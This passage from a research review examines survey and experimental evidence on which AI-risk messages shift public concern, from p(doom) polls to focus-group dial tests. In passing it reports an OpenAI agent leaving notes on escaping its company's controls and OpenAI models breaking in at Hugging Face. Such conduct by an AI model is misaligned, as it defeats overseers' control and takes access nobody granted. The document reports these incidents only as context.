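The method is quick and rough. A comment that blames greed and predicts extinction can count under only one theme, so the ranking depends on how Claude drew the boundaries between themes. A few popular comments can also supply most of a theme's upvotes. For example, the theme comparing private AI companies to "hundreds of privately owned Los Alamos" drew 263 upvotes from three comments. gabrielrecc did not report checking the sorting against human judgment. Rajadesingan, who used an OpenAI model to decide which Times articles dealt with social issues, had two people independently label 100 of them and found that the model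 was right 90% of the time.

The response would have looked different at another venue. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a technology columnist recounts posting on Bluesky, a social network, about a report that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to escape the company's controls. Many of the replies were hostile. Some called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt, and others insisted that software is no cause for worry because it has no intentions. The same two views drew 8% of the upvotes under Soares's essay.

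## Experiments on which AI risk messages persuade people

In December 2022, before Bradshaw's post, Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults, who read an article or watched a video about AI risk. Before and after, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. *Paper Summary*, published by the Existential Risk Observatory, the campaigning group that ran the study, reports that the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% and that videos had more effect than articles. Every participant received a warning, so there was no comparison group, and some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

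The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023. Readers of a Time magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, raised their estimates by 11 points on average, while readers of another Time article raised theirs by about 4. Only 50 people saw each item, so a few extreme answers could explain much of the gap.

### Grace and Young's polls

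In 2024, Grace and Young polled Americans on their ten arguments. They were curious whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one.

Participants first gave their p(doom), here the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again. Grace and Young introduced the eleventh argument, a control, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

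Of the 500 participants in the main round, 65% gave the same p(doom) twice, 20% (about 100) raised it and 15% (about 75) lowered it. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the poll is weak evidence that the arguments worked at all.

Grace put the average rise, excluding the control argument, at "about 1.3%". She probably meant percentage points, because participants answered in percentages. Their answers averaged 24%, so a typical argument would have moved the average to about 25%. If she meant a relative increase, the change was about a third of a percentage point.

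The effect reversed when Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries. One reader of the results suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which might cancel the effect of seeing an objection. The chess comment includes no objections to its argument, which may have helped it appeal to Times readers.

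Participants rated the control argument the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was third from the bottom at raising p(doom). Their ratings for all eleven averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. A LessWrong reader suggested that people may simply have found the control a good argument about music. If so, people can approve of an argument without becoming more worried about AI, and a recommendation at the Times is much closer to a rating than to a change of belief.

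The three arguments that raised p(doom) most were about familiar human processes getting out of control: people using AI for bad ends, AI producing catastrophic tools, and events moving too fast. Next came the three closest to the chess comment, which described AI as a second species, as a competent agent with its own goals, and as a superior decision-maker. Their lower rank counts somewhat against the comment, but the result for speed supports it, since the parent's story is largely about how suddenly the daughter pulled ahead. The ranking is also rough. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each argument and only about 16 of those changed their answer.

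The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised Grace because advocates use it so often. One reader noted that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while the median participant answered 11%. The reader suspected that people overstate their p(doom) and then move towards whatever number the experts give. If so, the argument may have failed because 5% was too low, and the 10% in Klein's column would have lowered fewer people's estimates.

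The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider raised and lowered their answers more often, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower initial answers, perhaps because options such as "<1%" made small probabilities seem acceptable. Grace called the poll "small and scrappy" and said she had not checked it carefully for errors.

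Researchers get much larger figures when they ask people directly whether their views have changed. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% reported more concern afterwards. People who have just read a warning may well say it worried them, even if their estimate of the danger is the same as before.

### Jobs and children against extinction

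Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would be most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages from the 18, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling.

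Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures which messages people prefer, not whether any message changes their beliefs. Because respondents have to choose, some theme must finish last even if all six worry them. A message about extinction could raise someone's concern and still lose to one about jobs. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, and a single unpopular message accounted for most of the poor score for mental health.

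Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail:

- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding on more tightly to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development feel unrealistic.
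- People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three are well-known ideas in psychology, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these ideas apply to messages about AI. An April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, offers some indirect support, though it did not test any messages. Daily worry about AI was more closely related to expecting net harm from it than to expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that harms such as job loss are easier to imagine, but added that the question about net harm may simply cover more kinds of concern.

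A later forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, repeats the three explanations and cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works. In that survey, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about extinction increased. Trippenbach and colleagues had earlier said that such concern held steady at around 60% in various polls. Even if concern did fall, that would not show that the warnings failed, because the public's experience of AI also changed greatly in those years.

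The chess comment avoids these three obstacles better than most warnings do. It never mentions death, and readers don't need to understand exponential growth to follow a story about a parent who starts losing within weeks. Many can also relate to it personally because they have seen a child or a younger colleague become better than them at something. But that experience doesn't show them what they would lose if an AI overtook them.

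The success of messages about children also doesn't show that the chess comment would persuade people, because those messages were about harm to children. People in focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to AI chatbots. In the comment, the daughter is in no danger. She stands for the AI, and her parent stands for the people at risk. Fearing for a child's safety feels very different from losing to a child at chess, and of the two, Trippenbach and colleagues tested only appeals to the fear.

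Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the result. They want to mobilise the public around everyday harms, hoping to win regulations that would reduce catastrophic risks as well, and the ranking supports that strategy. But they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see those warnings fail.

### Whether warnings of extinction change minds

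The strongest evidence that such warnings do have an effect comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about existential risk, a second read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across groups.

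The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. They acknowledged that the capability question may mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be.

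Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This fits the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues but undermines their conclusion that existential risk is an ineffective theme, because warnings of extinction can change people's beliefs about it even when other problems worry them more.

The tone of a warning also matters. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans were randomly assigned to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of those who read nothing.

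All three articles increased support for regulating AI, with no significant difference between them. Fear and the belief that regulation would work were both associated with support for it. The chess comment is closest to the frightening article, so it may raise concern effectively, but it gives readers no reason to think anything can be done. Johanna called the dissertation "highly imperfect", and it used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

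Longer reading may not change people's views on loss of human control, the chess comment's main subject. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on the dangers of AI. Afterwards, these readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was too weak to show whether their views on loss of control had changed. The group was small, and the questions about control were different before and after the reading, which made a change harder to detect.

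Nate Soares's talk at Harvard University in March 2026 gave people far more time with the arguments. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions from Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. He then took audience questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates and 6 lowering them. The table groups respondents by how familiar they said they had been with the arguments, and omits one person who had heard nothing about them.

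| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' answers shifted most, which is encouraging for anyone writing for newspaper readers, but they came from the same self-selected, already worried audience. The fall among experts comes from two people. The comparison covers only about half of the audience of roughly 180. There was no control group that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated talk, so the effect of Soares's arguments can't be separated from social pressure to agree with a speaker. Soares also co-authored the survey.

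The Harvard audience became more worried despite hearing counterarguments, while most of Grace and Young's participants whose views changed after reading counterarguments became less worried. This may be because Soares was there to reply, much as Grace's reader had suggested, but the audiences and formats differed in too many other ways to be sure.

### Stories and analogies

None of these experiments used the chess comment or compared an analogy with the same warning in plain terms. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises the closest study, which Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short text about one risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some texts followed a single victim, and others gave statistics on the scale of the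 problem.

Both kinds of message raised concern, but the stories about one victim raised it more. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but it was only 0.06 on the study's measure of concern, which gives little reason to expect a large gain from telling a story. Readers also rated the stories as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for most of the difference. This finding is less certain than the main result, since readers may have rated a story as more vivid because it had already affected them more.

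The most compelling text was a story about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was also the only hypothetical one, which suggests that a story can be compelling even if nothing like it has happened yet. The study's summary also recommends analogies that are easy to imagine, but Ward's experiment did not test any. The chess comment is vivid but has no victim in Ward's sense.

Other evidence on stories is mixed. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021 in which all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators were emailed, with the type of email chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information, or gave only background on the organisation sending them. Stories increased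 engagement (clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar) by 30% over the background email, about as much as expert information did. The experiment measured real behaviour by people with power over policy, but engagement shows interest rather than agreement, and the emails were not about extinction.

In the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, the message that lowered the mental health theme's results was also a story of sorts, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. But it was only one sentence long, so it could hardly build up to a reversal as the chess comment does over several paragraphs.

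The comment also describes AI as if it were a person, with motives and a will to win. Hou and colleagues tested this kind of language in their main experiment. They gave 718 people matching texts about language models or recommendation systems, some of which described the technology in human terms. Opinions changed about equally with either version. If the same is true of warnings, little of the comment's appeal comes from calling AI systems "entities" with motives. But the texts in the experiment were neutral explanations, and none described AI as an opponent.

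### Real incidents in place of expert warnings

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions with dials as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests. The first script presented warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

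For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says catastrophic risks no longer came across as implausible fearmongering. Participants began to mention films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, possibly because the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction.

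That acknowledgement was another change between the rounds, and Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The incident alone may therefore not explain the improvement. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and focus groups are too small to represent the public. Still, conservatives' weak response to the executives' warnings is consistent with Grace and Young's polls, in which expert opinion came last. Dwarf Planet relied on neither experts nor a real incident, and in March 2023 there was no comparable break-in to describe.
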